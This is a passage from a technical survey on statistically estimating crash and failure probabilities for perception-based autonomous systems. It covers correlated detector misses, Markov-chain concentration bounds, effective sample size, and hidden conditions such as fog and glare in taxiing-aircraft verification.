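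That figure holds only if misses are independent. If a miss followed a miss with probability 0.7, the probability of twenty consecutive misses starting at a given frame would be $0.01 \times 0.7^{19}$, about one in 88,000.

Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car following 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h. At the end of the road, the front car brakes suddenly. The car behind brakes if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres, and the run counts as a crash if the distance falls below 2 metres. Each run, or rollout, has 100 steps of 0.05 seconds.

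The only random event at each step is whether the detector sees the car ahead. Once that is settled, the braking and the next state follow without further chance. If $s_{t-1}$ is the state before step $t$ and $a_t$ is the detector's output, "detected" or "missed", the probability of a run from a given starting state is

$$p(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_{t-1}).$$

The error model supplies $\pi$. To build it, the researchers trained an image-based detector on KITTI, a set of labelled photographs of traffic. They then trained a small network to predict how likely the detector was to find an obstacle, given the obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility. Successive detections in this model are dependent, because a miss delays braking and so changes the distance to the obstacle in the next frame. But given that distance and the other listed properties, a miss in the previous frame does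 not make another miss more likely.

To find crashes, Innes and Ramamoorthy used importance sampling with a second small network, which sets an artificial detection probability for each distance between the cars. They trained it in ten stages:

1. Simulate 100 runs with the current artificial probabilities.
2. Rank the runs by a measure of danger, such as the smallest distance between the cars, and keep the most dangerous few per cent.
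3. Adjust the network so that it makes such runs more likely, giving more weight to runs that are also likely under the original error model.

The threshold for "most dangerous" moves closer to an actual crash with each stage, so the method can start learning before it has seen any crash. The method then computes its estimate from a final set of 100 runs, counting each crash by its importance weight.

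The researchers raised the training weights to the power 0.1 so that a few runs with very large weights would not dominate the training. They left the weights in the final estimate unchanged, because raising them to this power would have biased the estimate.

The trained network left the detection probability almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered it where a missed detection could cause a crash. It produced 52 crashes in 100 runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo produced none in 10,000. Including the training stages, the new method needed little more than a tenth as many simulations as plain Monte Carlo.

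A simpler method with a flat 50% detection probability produced even more crashes, 77 in 100 runs. But those runs included many missed detections at distances where they didn't affect safety, so the crashes were far less likely under the original error model. The simpler method estimated the crash probability at about $3 \times 10^{-48}$, while the adaptive method estimated it at $5 \times 10^{-15}$. With 1,000 runs, the simpler method's estimate rose by four orders of magnitude but was still much too low.

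The accuracy of the adaptive estimate is uncertain. Its standard error was about three quarters of its value, even after averaging ten repetitions. There is no reference value to compare it with, because plain simulation would need about $2 \times 10^{16}$ runs for a relative error of 10%. Two other measures of danger gave $2 \times 10^{-15}$ and $7 \times 10^{-15}$, which suggests that the order of magnitude is right for this error model.

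Innes and Ramamoorthy's model probably doesn't describe missed detections in a real car correctly. They admit that weather, time of day and reflections also affect detection and that the model leaves them out. These conditions usually last for the whole five seconds of a run, but the model averages over them separately at each step, which removes the bursts of missed detections they would cause.

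### From missed frames to hazardous sequences

Engineers who write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, face the same difficulty. They can measure a detector's errors frame by frame, but the safety requirement concerns crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two by splitting the probability of a crash from a given hazard into three factors:

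$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation, pattern}) \times P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{situation}).$$

The situation is one, such as driving towards a stopped car, in which a wrong action would cause a crash. The pattern is a sequence of misperceptions long enough to cause that action. Testers can calculate the middle factor by measuring only the detector.

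Salay and colleagues analyze a car approaching a stopped car, using a lidar-based detector that processes ten frames per second. A separate program, the tracker, stores objects from earlier frames and drops one only after nine missed detections in a row. From a simulation and the physics of braking, the researchers concluded that a crash becomes unavoidable only if the approaching car then fails to brake for at least another 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses. The longest approach, at 40 km/h, has 55 frames.

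If $p$ is the probability of a miss in one frame and misses are independent, the probability of the pattern is at most

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, p^l (1-p)^{55-l}.$$

In ordinary scenes the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. The upper confidence limit was 6.7%, which makes the sum about 0.001%. In crowded scenes the measured rate was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but with only 67 frames the upper limit was 11%, which makes the sum 0.2%. Crowded scenes were rare, but they accounted for almost nine tenths of the combined bound of one in 10,000 approaches because the small sample made their upper limit so high.

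Even the 11% limit is too low, because it comes from the normal approximation, which is unreliable for three misses in 67 frames. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a limit of about 15%, which would raise the sum for crowded scenes to nearly 4%.

The formula is conservative in one respect, because it counts any 14 misses, whereas the tracker loses the car only after nine in a row. If misses were independent at a rate of 6.7%, nine in a row would occur in only about one approach in a billion. But bursts can easily outweigh this margin. If the miss rate stayed at 6.7% and each miss had a 0.7 probability of being followed by another, about 0.9% of approaches would contain 14 misses in a row, roughly 750 times the formula's figure.

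Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose it never detects one in every 1,000 stopped cars. This adds about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per frame, but also one failure per 1,000 approaches, which is ten times their entire bound. They therefore propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. To use them, a tester would need to know how common unusual cars are and how persistently the detector misses them, which a set of unrelated test images cannot show.

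*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the same counts of nine and five frames, but its monitor classifies even a single miss as hazardous if the missed car is in a critical region ahead. This avoids any assumption about sequences, but it counts many misses that would not lead to a crash.

### Hazards that stay hard to detect

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, try to give a safety guarantee that accounts for persistent misses. Their robot uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to recognise places it should not enter, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. A control program keeps the robot out of those places. This fails if the robot enters an unsafe region before the model detects it.

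The researchers note that a region that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. Their theorem therefore sets aside a share $\gamma$ of situations in which detection may fail completely. For the rest, it uses a deliberately low detection probability that depends on the distance to the region. If the robot gathers enough observations as it moves, the probability that it ever enters an unsafe region is at most $\delta$, which includes $\gamma$.

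The published guarantee, that at least 90% of trajectories will be safe, makes less allowance for persistence than the theorem does. The main text assigns a third of the permitted risk to $\gamma$, but the calculation in the appendix sets $\gamma$ to zero. It assumes a detection probability of about 75% per observation, a lower confidence bound on the 85% measured on test images. At top speed, the robot has time for three observations before it reaches a region four metres away. The calculation multiplies the three probabilities of a miss, which gives a probability of $0.25^3$, or about 1.6%, that the robot misses the region every time.

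If a miss were instead followed by another with probability 0.7, all three would fail with probability $0.25 \times 0.7^2$, or about 12%, which is more than the permitted 10%. In the extreme case, which Ravichandran and colleagues describe, the model always fails in a quarter of situations and works perfectly in the others, and the guarantee falls to 75%.

They support the 90% figure with simulated tests, in which the robot avoided the unsafe region in 28 of 30 trials. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for this result is 78 to 99%. That interval assumes independent trials, but these were five repetitions of each of six tasks, so the uncertainty may be larger. A real robot succeeded in 87% of 15 trials on unsafe tasks. Both results are compatible with the 90% guarantee, but also with a success rate of 80%, so they are not enough to determine how persistent the misses are.

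## Failure rates estimated from one long test run

A recorded drive of several hours is a single run with hundreds of thousands of camera frames. A tester may want to use it to estimate a per-frame rate, such as the share of frames in which a detector misses the car ahead. This works only for events the system survives, because a crash ends the run. Results from successive frames are also correlated. Software engineers worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, for programs whose next input depends on what the user has done before.

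### A Markov chain of software use

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing with random cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. In an interactive program, the probability of each input depends on earlier inputs, because a user who has just opened a menu will press different keys from one who is typing. Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, therefore generate the inputs with a Markov chain.

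In their example, a user moves a cursor through a menu of five items, three of which respond only after the user has selected a project. The state of this "usage chain" records where the cursor is and whether a project exists, and each transition corresponds to an input. The tester estimates the transition probabilities from recordings of an earlier version or, if there are none, treats all possible inputs as equally likely. A walk from start to exit gives one test sequence, with 20 inputs on average.

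A second chain, the "testing chain", records the test results. It starts as a copy of the usage chain with all counts at zero, and each test sequence adds one to the count of every transition it contains. When the software fails, the tester inserts a new failure state at that point. The tester then converts the counts to probabilities and uses them to calculate the probability $R$ that a sequence ends without a failure and the expected number of steps between failures.

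To decide when to stop, Whittaker and Thomason compare the two chains. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ in the usage chain, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the same probability in the testing chain and $\rho_i$ is the stationary probability of state $i$ in the usage chain, the difference between the chains is

$$D = \sum_i \rho_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}}.$$

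Testing can stop once $D$ is small and hardly changes. A failure raises $D$, and only further sequences without failures bring it down again.

A small $D$ shows that the test resembled the expected use, but it does not limit the uncertainty in $R$, which equals 1 until the first failure. After 150 sequences without a failure, the Clopper–Pearson bound would still allow a failure probability of about 2% per sequence.

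A tester can write down the usage chain for a menu in advance because it describes users' habits. But a neural controller influences its own inputs, so each new network might need a different chain.

### When one test result depends on the last

The sequences from a usage chain are independent of each other, but many real test suites have a fixed order that puts similar tests next to each other. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, examined three programs with such suites: the source code formatter Indent, the compiler GCC, and Space, an interpreter from an aerospace application. They recorded each test as $Z = 1$ for a failure and $Z = 0$ for a pass, and asked how many earlier results help predict the next one.

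In a Markov chain of order $r$, the next result depends on the previous $r$ results:

$$P(Z_{m+1} = 1 \mid Z_m, Z_{m-1}, \dots) = P(Z_{m+1} = 1 \mid Z_m, \dots, Z_{m-r+1}).$$

A first-order chain needs two probabilities, one for a failure after a pass and one for a failure after a failure. A third-order chain needs eight, and it becomes an ordinary Markov chain if its state is defined as the last three results.

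Indent failed 27 of 152 tests. Eleven of the failures came directly after another failure, compared with about five expected if the results were independent. The probability of a failure was 13% after a pass and 41% after a failure, and a first-order Markov chain described the sequence well. The GCC results required a third-order chain, in which the probability of a failure was 4% after three passes and 68% after three failures. The evidence for the third order is weaker, since many of the patterns of passes and failures were too rare to compare reliably.

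Test results from a version of the program Space with one fault showed no dependence. Results from a version with five faults did, but no Markov chain up to third order fitted them. The first 10,000 tests of that version were random and gave independent results. Researchers had added the other 3,555 to exercise rarely used parts of the code, and many of these triggered the same fault one after another.

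The programs kept no memory of earlier tests, so the dependence came from the order in which the tests were run. When Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill ran each suite in 30 random orders, every test gave the same result as before, and the dependence was no longer detectable.

They also report that modelling the dependence changed the estimated failure probability from 17.8% to 18.0% for Indent and from 6.5% to 6.4% for GCC. These changes probably have little to do with dependence. Indent's first figure is 27 failures in 152 tests, and its second works out as 27 in 150 because the fitting procedure omits the last two tests, both of which passed. GCC's change amounts to two or three failures in 2,424 tests and may well have a similar cause. A Markov chain fitted to a sequence of results will nearly always reproduce the share of failures in that sequence, so dependence mainly affects the margin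 of error.

### Effective sample size

Let $Z_t$ be 1 if the detector misses the car in frame $t$ and 0 otherwise, let $\theta$ be the long-run share of misses, and let $c_k$ be the correlation between results $k$ frames apart. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances. Among $N$ frames there are $N-k$ pairs at distance $k$, and each counts twice, so the average $\bar Z$ has variance

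$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Z) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)c_k\right].$$

If the run is much longer than the correlation lasts, the bracket is close to $\kappa = 1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1} c_k$, so the effective sample size is about $N/\kappa$. If the frames were independent, $\kappa$ would be 1.

In the two-state chain, where a miss follows a detection with probability $a$ and another miss with probability $b$,

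$$P(Z_{t+1}=1) = a + (b-a)\,P(Z_t=1),$$

so any departure from the long-run share shrinks by the factor $\lambda = b-a$ at each frame. This means that $c_k = \lambda^k$, and the geometric series gives

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{2\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

The detector with bursts of misses had $a = 1/30$ and $b = 0.7$, so $\lambda = 2/3$ and $\kappa = 5$. For this detector, 10,000 consecutive frames give an estimate of the miss rate only as precise as 2,000 independent frames would. The standard error is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 0.30 if all 10,000 frames were independent.

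The same chain arises if, in each frame, the detector repeats its last result with probability 2/3 and otherwise draws a new one with a 10% chance of a miss. About 3,333 of the 10,000 results are then new draws. The effective sample size is even smaller because some draws last for more frames than others and so count for more in the average.

For Indent, $\lambda$ is about 0.28, so if the 152 tests can be treated as a sample from a longer sequence of the same kind, they give about as much information as 86 independent tests. The standard error rises from 3.1 to 4.1 percentage points, which matters far more than the 0.2-point change in the estimate.

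Shuffling the results does not reduce this error. It removes the visible correlation between neighbouring results, but the share of failures is the same in any order, so its variance is too.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the spectral gap

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than the normal approximation, but one that is valid for any number of samples. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, proved a version for Markov chains. If the chain starts in its stationary distribution and every result lies between 0 and 1, then

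$$P\big(|\bar Z - \theta| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,2N\varepsilon^2\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ describes how well the next state can be predicted from the present one. Suppose we use the present state to predict the next value of a quantity that depends on the state. Then $\lambda$ is the largest ratio, over all such quantities, of the prediction's standard deviation to the quantity's own. It is 0 for independent samples and $b-a$, or 2/3, for the two-state chain.

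The spectral gap is $\gamma = 1-\lambda$. A chain is reversible if it has the same statistics when run backwards. For a reversible chain with finitely many states, $\lambda$ is the second largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition probabilities. The largest eigenvalue is 1, so $\gamma$ is the gap between the two. When the gap is large, the chain's state soon depends very little on where the chain started.

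Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives the half-width of a 95% interval:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{\ln 40}{2N}}.$$

With 10,000 frames, the half-width is about 0.014 for independent results and 0.030 for the chain with bursts. It grows by a factor of $\sqrt5$, as the standard error does.

Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, derives the factor by comparing the chain with one that either stays in its present state, with probability $\lambda$, or draws a new state from the stationary distribution. This comparison chain is the most persistent one with the given $\lambda$, and the detector with bursts is already of this type. The proof then uses Hoeffding's original result to bound the contribution of each step separately. No smaller factor would work for every chain, because a two-state chain that spends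 half its time in each state needs the full factor for small errors.

If a run does not start in the stationary distribution, Fan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the right-hand side by the largest ratio of a state's starting probability to its stationary probability. If every run of the detector began with a miss, this ratio would be 10, and the half-width would rise from 0.030 to 0.039. The tester can also discard the first part of the run, known as the burn-in.

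### Why rare failures need a different bound

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the results, so its bound must hold even for the largest possible variance, 1/4, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%. At a rate of one in 10,000, the variance is about 0.0001, but the half-width at 10,000 frames would still be 0.030, 300 times the rate itself.

A Bernstein-type bound also uses the variance. Gyori and Paulin (2018), in *Non-asymptotic confidence intervals for MCMC in practice*, give one for reversible chains. If the run starts in the stationary distribution, it becomes

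$$P\big(|\bar Z-\theta|\ge\varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2(\kappa+0.8)\,\theta(1-\theta) + 10C\varepsilon/\gamma}\right),$$

where $C$ is the largest possible distance between a single result and $\theta$. When failures are rare, $\theta(1-\theta)$ is small and the bound becomes much tighter than Hoeffding's. The following table compares the methods for chains with $\lambda = 2/3$.

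| Method | 95% half-width with 10,000 frames and 10% misses | Frames needed for a 10% relative error at one miss in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.013 | 19 million |
| Bernstein | 0.025 | 54 million |
| Hoeffding | 0.030 | 92 billion |

The normal approximation needs the fewest frames, but Gyori and Paulin found that it often understates the error for yes-or-no events. In one example, they used MCMC to estimate the probability that a space shuttle's O-rings would fail at a given temperature. They repeated the simulation 100,000 times and compared the spread of the estimates with the predicted errors. The normal approximation considerably underestimated the large errors, while the Bernstein bound remained valid.

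The Bernstein bound may not hold for chains with infinitely many states. It relies on a theorem by Paulin, and Fan and colleagues reported in 2018 that the published proof was incomplete for such chains. This gap does not affect the two-state detector, but it could affect a model of a car, whose position and speed can take infinitely many values.

### Testing a threshold on correlated samples

Often a tester only needs to know whether a failure rate is above or below a limit $r$. Gyori and Paulin (2014) offer three tests for this in *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo*. All three assume a reversible chain that has reached its stationary distribution. To ensure stationarity, they discard at least the first $30/\gamma$ samples, which is 90 frames for the detector with bursts.

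The simplest test fixes the number of frames in advance and checks whether the average is above $r$. The tester accepts either answer if the true rate is within a margin $d$ of the limit. Outside this margin, the probability of a wrong answer is at most $\exp(-\gamma d^2 N)$, so an error probability of $\delta$ requires

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma d^2}.$$

With a miss-rate limit of 20%, a margin of one percentage point and an error probability of 1%, testing the detector takes about 138,000 frames. This is more than necessary, because the detector's true miss rate of 10% is far below the limit.

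The second test can stop early. It compares the number of misses so far with the number expected at the limit, and stops when the difference reaches

$$M = \frac{\ln\big(2/\sqrt{\delta\xi}\big)}{2\gamma d}.$$

The procedure makes this comparison only at certain points, each a fraction $\xi$ later than the one before, because every check adds a chance of error. For the detector, with $\xi = 0.3$, the difference must reach 540 misses. At a true rate of 10%, it grows by 0.1 per frame on average, so it reaches 540 after about 5,400 frames. With random variation and the wait between checks included, the expected run length is at most about 11,000 frames.

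The third test needs no margin. At the $i$-th check, after $n_i$ frames, it requires a difference of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_i}{\gamma}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 1 + 2\ln i\right)}.$$

The chance of a wrong answer at that check is then at most $\delta/(e\,i^2)$, and the sum of these chances over all checks stays below $\delta$ however long the test lasts. For the detector, the expected length of the test is at most about 20,000 frames. If the true rate equals the limit, the test will probably never stop.

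Independent runs are the special case $\gamma = 1$, so the third test could also replace the unsound stopping rule that Zarei and colleagues used.

Gyori and Paulin tried the tests on 1,000 independent MCMC chains of two million steps each. The chains sampled the unknown parameters of a biochemical model, and the tests assessed how often a protein reached a certain concentration. In every setting they tried, the second test gave a wrong answer in at most 0.3% of chains and the third in at most 0.1%. Both rates were below the permitted error, so the tests were probably more conservative than necessary in this example.

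### Conditions that the run never visits

In practice, the tester rarely knows the gap, and the sequence of misses may not show it. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for fuzzing, which tests software by repeatedly altering an input to find one that triggers a bug. In the paper's model, the inputs form a Markov chain if each depends only on the one before. If the fuzzing program also uses stored information, the chain's state has to include it. The sequence of outcomes, bug or no bug, is generally not a Markov chain, so the relevant gap is that of the chain of inputs and any stored information.

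A tester who accounts only for the correlation between successive results can greatly overestimate how precisely a long run measures the failure rate. Suppose that fog is present 10% of the time, and that the detector misses the car ahead in 55% of foggy frames and 5% of clear ones, so the overall miss rate is 10%. Given the weather, misses are independent from frame to frame. At each frame, the weather stays the same with probability 0.999 and is otherwise redrawn, with a 10% chance of fog. The correlation between successive results is then only 0.25, and a tester who fits a two-state Markov chain to the misses will conclude that 10,000 frames estimate the miss rate as precisely as 6,000 independent frames would. The correct number is about 22, because the weather changes so slowly that results many frames apart are still correlated.

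Gyori and Paulin estimate the gap from correlations at longer distances. The $k$-th root of the correlation at distance $k$ approaches $\lambda$ as $k$ grows. For the misses in this example, this root is 0.25 at a distance of one frame and 0.985 at 100 frames, while the true $\lambda$ is 0.999. Estimates at longer distances are noisier, so they increase the distance step by step and accept the result only if the run has more than $100/\hat\gamma$ samples, where $\hat\gamma$ is the estimated gap. With the correct gap of 0.001, the run would need more than 100,000 frames.

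This safeguard fails if the run contains no fog, which happens in about a third of 10,000-frame runs. The misses then look independent and the estimated gap is close to 1, so the run seems more than long enough. The tester would report a miss rate of 5%, with a margin of error below half a percentage point, although the true rate is 10%.

Kachaiev points out that the inequality remains valid if the tester replaces $\lambda$ with any larger value below 1. The tester might therefore get a cautious value from outside the run, for example from weather records if the weather is the slowest influence on the detector.

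Controllers with memory can also make $\lambda = 1$, in which case Fan and colleagues' main inequality gives no information. If the state includes the last 100 images, for example, 99 of them remain one step later, so the current state determines part of the next one exactly. Gyori and Paulin's 2018 paper gives bounds for non-reversible chains that use a "pseudo spectral gap", which measures how much the dependence on the starting state fades over several steps instead of one. This gap can be positive even when the ordinary gap is zero, but the bounds are looser.

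### Thinning, batches and separate runs

Thinning means keeping only every $m$-th result, which reduces the correlation but discards data. For the detector with bursts, keeping every tenth result from 10,000 frames leaves 1,000 results with an effective sample size of 966, compared with 2,000 for the full set. Thinning is useful when checking a frame takes much more effort than recording it. If a person has time to label only 1,000 frames, frames spaced ten apart give almost five times the effective sample size of consecutive ones.

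The method of batch means keeps all the data and needs no estimate of the gap. The tester divides the run into $B$ consecutive batches of equal length, calculates the miss rate in each, and treats these rates as independent observations. If $s$ is their standard deviation, the standard error of the overall rate is about $s/\sqrt B$. For the detector with bursts, 20 batches of 500 frames give a half-width of about 0.014, close to the 0.013 calculated from the known correlation.

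Batches must be much longer than the correlation lasts. In the fog example, neighbouring batches of 500 frames usually have the same weather, so the calculated interval would typically be less than half as wide as it should be. Batch means also cannot account for fog if none occurred during the run.

Separate runs do better if the tester draws each run's starting weather from the weather's long-run distribution. Twenty runs of 500 frames would then have an effective sample size of about 93, compared with 22 for one run of the same total length, and the chance of seeing no fog would fall from a third to about 4%. The tester can calculate the standard error from the 20 separate miss rates without knowing the correlation within a run. Under Gyori and Paulin's 2018 bounds, one long run and several shorter ones differ very little, but the bounds assume that each run is much longer than its burn-in.

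Xu and colleagues also use repeated runs, and their method works even when the tester cannot observe the fuzzing program's stored information. However, their runs all start from the same input, so the average over many runs approaches the expected rate for runs of that length, which may differ from the long-run rate. If all 20 drives in the fog example began in clear weather, the expected miss rate would be about 6% instead of 10%, and adding more drives of the same length would not correct the error. Discarding a burn-in from each drive would correct it, but by the $30/\gamma$ rule the burn-in would take 30,000 frames per drive.

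## An aircraft taxiing by camera

Developers often have thousands of separate labelled camera images but few complete runs. Such images show how often a network errs in each situation, but not how errors at successive steps are related. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses such images to calculate failure probabilities for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, but it assumes that the network's errors at successive steps are independent once the aircraft's true position and heading are known.

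### From labelled images to a Markov chain

In Boeing's system, a network called TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer. A run fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the line, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns more than 35° away from the line, which makes it hard to manoeuvre.

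Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the true position into five bins, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into left, straight and right, with the limits at about 12° to either side. They sorted TaxiNet's estimates into the same bins. Then they ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings and counted the results in a confusion matrix. The matrix for the heading is:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
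|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

If $C[s,\hat s]$ is the number of images with true state $s$ and estimate $\hat s$, the model uses the share in each row as a probability:

$$\alpha(\hat s \mid s) = \frac{C[s,\hat s]}{\sum_{r} C[s,r]}.$$

A second matrix does the same for the position. TaxiNet put 70% of the headings and 62% of the positions in the correct bin. The researchers treat errors in heading and position as independent of each other and note that a joint matrix would be more precise.

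The controller goes straight, turns left or turns right. If $g(\hat s)$ is its action and $f(s,a)$ is the aircraft's next state after action $a$, the closed loop is a Markov chain with

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_{\hat s \,:\, f(s,\,g(\hat s)) = s'} \alpha(\hat s \mid s).$$

The camera and the network appear only through $\alpha$, so the size of the chain does not depend on the size of the network. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the failure probability from the chain without simulating any runs. Let $u_n(s)$ be the probability of a failure within $n$ movements from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already a failure, and otherwise

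$$u_n(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, u_{n-1}(s'), \qquad u_0(s) = 0.$$

An aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight can leave the taxiway after three movements. TaxiNet often misclassifies a straight heading as a left one, so the controller turns right with probability 0.266, which leaves the aircraft in the next bin to the right and heading right. The controller then fails to turn back with probability 0.199, which takes the aircraft into the outermost bin, and fails again with probability 0.172, which takes it off the taxiway. The probability of leaving by this route is the product of the three, about 0.9%. The probability for the same route on the left is less than 0.01%, because TaxiNet rarely misclassifies a left heading.

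The probability of turning too far within three movements is 1.7%. Both probabilities grow with the length of the run. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short run sufficient because the system only steers between neighbouring waypoints.

### Run-time guards and confidence intervals

A run-time guard checks each image while the system is operating and rejects those on which the network will probably be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived their guard from TaxiNet's internal values on 5,554 other images. One of its rules applied to 755 of those images, and the network was off by more than 1 metre or 5° on all of them. On the main set, the guard rejected 17.9% of the images, and the network's accuracy on the rest was 76% for heading and 66% for position.

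With the new matrices, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three movements falls from 0.9% to 0.4%, and the probability of turning too far falls from 1.7% to 0.8%. These figures assume that the system can replace a rejected image up to ten times before handing over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. In the model, each new image fails the check with probability 0.179, whether or not the previous one failed, so the probability of ten failures in a row is about three in 100 million. If a failed check were instead followed by another failure with probability 0.7, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.7% at every step. The pilot would then often have to take over, though this would not be dangerous in itself.

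The researchers also calculated confidence intervals with a tool called FACT, which accounts for the number of images behind each probability. At confidence levels from 95 to 99%, the upper bounds were at most about 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far. FACT could not analyze more than three movements within two hours, while PRISM analyzed a run ten times as long in under 0.1 seconds. To reach three movements with FACT, the researchers left out errors that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. On a shorter run, including these errors changed the results very little.

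*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses binomial confidence intervals to build a conservative perception model, and lets the error probabilities vary smoothly with the state instead of jumping between bins. But all such intervals assume that the images are drawn independently from the conditions of actual use. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and is retraining the network because of the errors in the matrices.

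### The effect of glare

In the taxiing model, the estimate at step $t$ depends only on the aircraft's true state at that step:

$$P(\hat s_t \mid s_t, \text{all earlier states and estimates}) = \alpha(\hat s_t \mid s_t).$$

This is conditional independence, which allows errors to be correlated over a run, because one error can move the aircraft to a position where another is more likely. But it rules out correlation among errors made in the same bin.

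Suppose that glare affects 10% of runs from beginning to end. In these runs the network is wrong on half of the frames, and in the others on one frame in 18. The overall error rate is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{18} = 0.1$. The probability that three given frames are all wrong is

$$0.1 \times 0.5^3 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{18}\right)^3 \approx 0.0127,$$

whereas three independent errors have a probability of $0.1^3$, or 0.001. Two wrong frames raise the probability of glare from 10% to 90%, so the third frame is wrong with a probability of about 46%. As in the example of missed detections in fog, errors cluster only because of a condition that the state leaves out.

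A confusion matrix cannot reveal the problem, because it would be the same in both cases. Averaging over a hidden condition can lower the calculated probability of several errors in a row but never raise it, because if $q$ is the error rate in a randomly chosen run, the average of $q^n$ is at least the $n$-th power of the average of $q$. In the taxiing model, the quickest way off the taxiway is three wrong movements in a row, so hidden glare could make the 0.9% figure too low.

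Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet chose the correct heading bin for 91% of images taken in bright light but only 54% of those taken in the dark. If half of all runs took place in each condition, and errors were independent within a run, three headings in a row would be wrong 4.9% of the time. A calculation that ignored lighting and used the pooled error rate of 27.5% would give 2.1%.

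The length of a step matters too. Each sideways movement in the model carries the aircraft across a whole bin of 3.2 metres. *SAVER* (2024), another study of TaxiNet, uses a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second. At that speed and a heading of 20°, crossing a bin takes almost two seconds, and a real controller would receive many images in that time. If the errors on those images were independent, they would partly cancel out and the model would be too pessimistic. If the errors persist for two seconds, however, they may also persist into the next step, and the model may be too optimistic.

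### Adding the lighting to the state

The model can be repaired by adding the lighting $\ell$ to the state, with a separate confusion matrix $\alpha_\ell$ for each condition:

$$P(s',\ell' \mid s,\ell) = P(\ell' \mid \ell) \sum_{\hat s \,:\, f(s,\,g(\hat s)) = s'} \alpha_\ell(\hat s \mid s).$$

The controller doesn't need to know the lighting. If the lighting stays the same throughout a run, as in the glare example, the failure probability is simply a weighted average over the conditions:

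$$\mu = 0.1\,\mu_{\text{glare}} + 0.9\,\mu_{\text{clear}}.$$

The repair requires images labelled with the lighting as well as the position and heading, and enough of them for every bin in every lighting condition. TaxiNet's smallest heading or position bin had 398 images. If a tenth of these showed glare, the error rate under glare in that bin would be estimated from about 40 images. With 20 errors, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate would run from 34% to 66%, so the probability of three errors in a row would range from 4% to 29%. The tester also needs to know how many runs have glare and, if the lighting can change during a run, needs recordings of how it changes.

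Watson and colleagues avoid the last two requirements. They treat a run as a sequence of scenarios, each with a fixed condition and length, and calculate a matrix of transition probabilities for each scenario. Multiplying these matrices gives the failure probability for a given sequence. They also derive rules that bound this probability for any order of conditions, so a tester can get a guarantee without knowing how often it is dark. This bound must cover the worst order, so it may be far above the average failure probability.

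An expert still has to name the conditions in advance, and errors must be independent within each condition. A tester could check for independence on recorded sequences. Among frames with the same bin and lighting, errors should be equally common after a correct estimate and after a wrong one. If they are more common after a wrong one, the state is missing a condition that affects errors, such as whether the surface is wet.

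Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address lighting that differs from that in the test data. They give each transition probability an interval instead of a single value and calculate the highest failure probability the intervals allow. With data from a new environment, they estimate the probability that its transition probabilities lie within the intervals. Testers can use this estimate to recognize when the original guarantee may not apply. However, the model draws new environmental conditions at every step, so it does not represent glare that lasts for a whole run.

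### Using checks on individual inputs in DeepDECS

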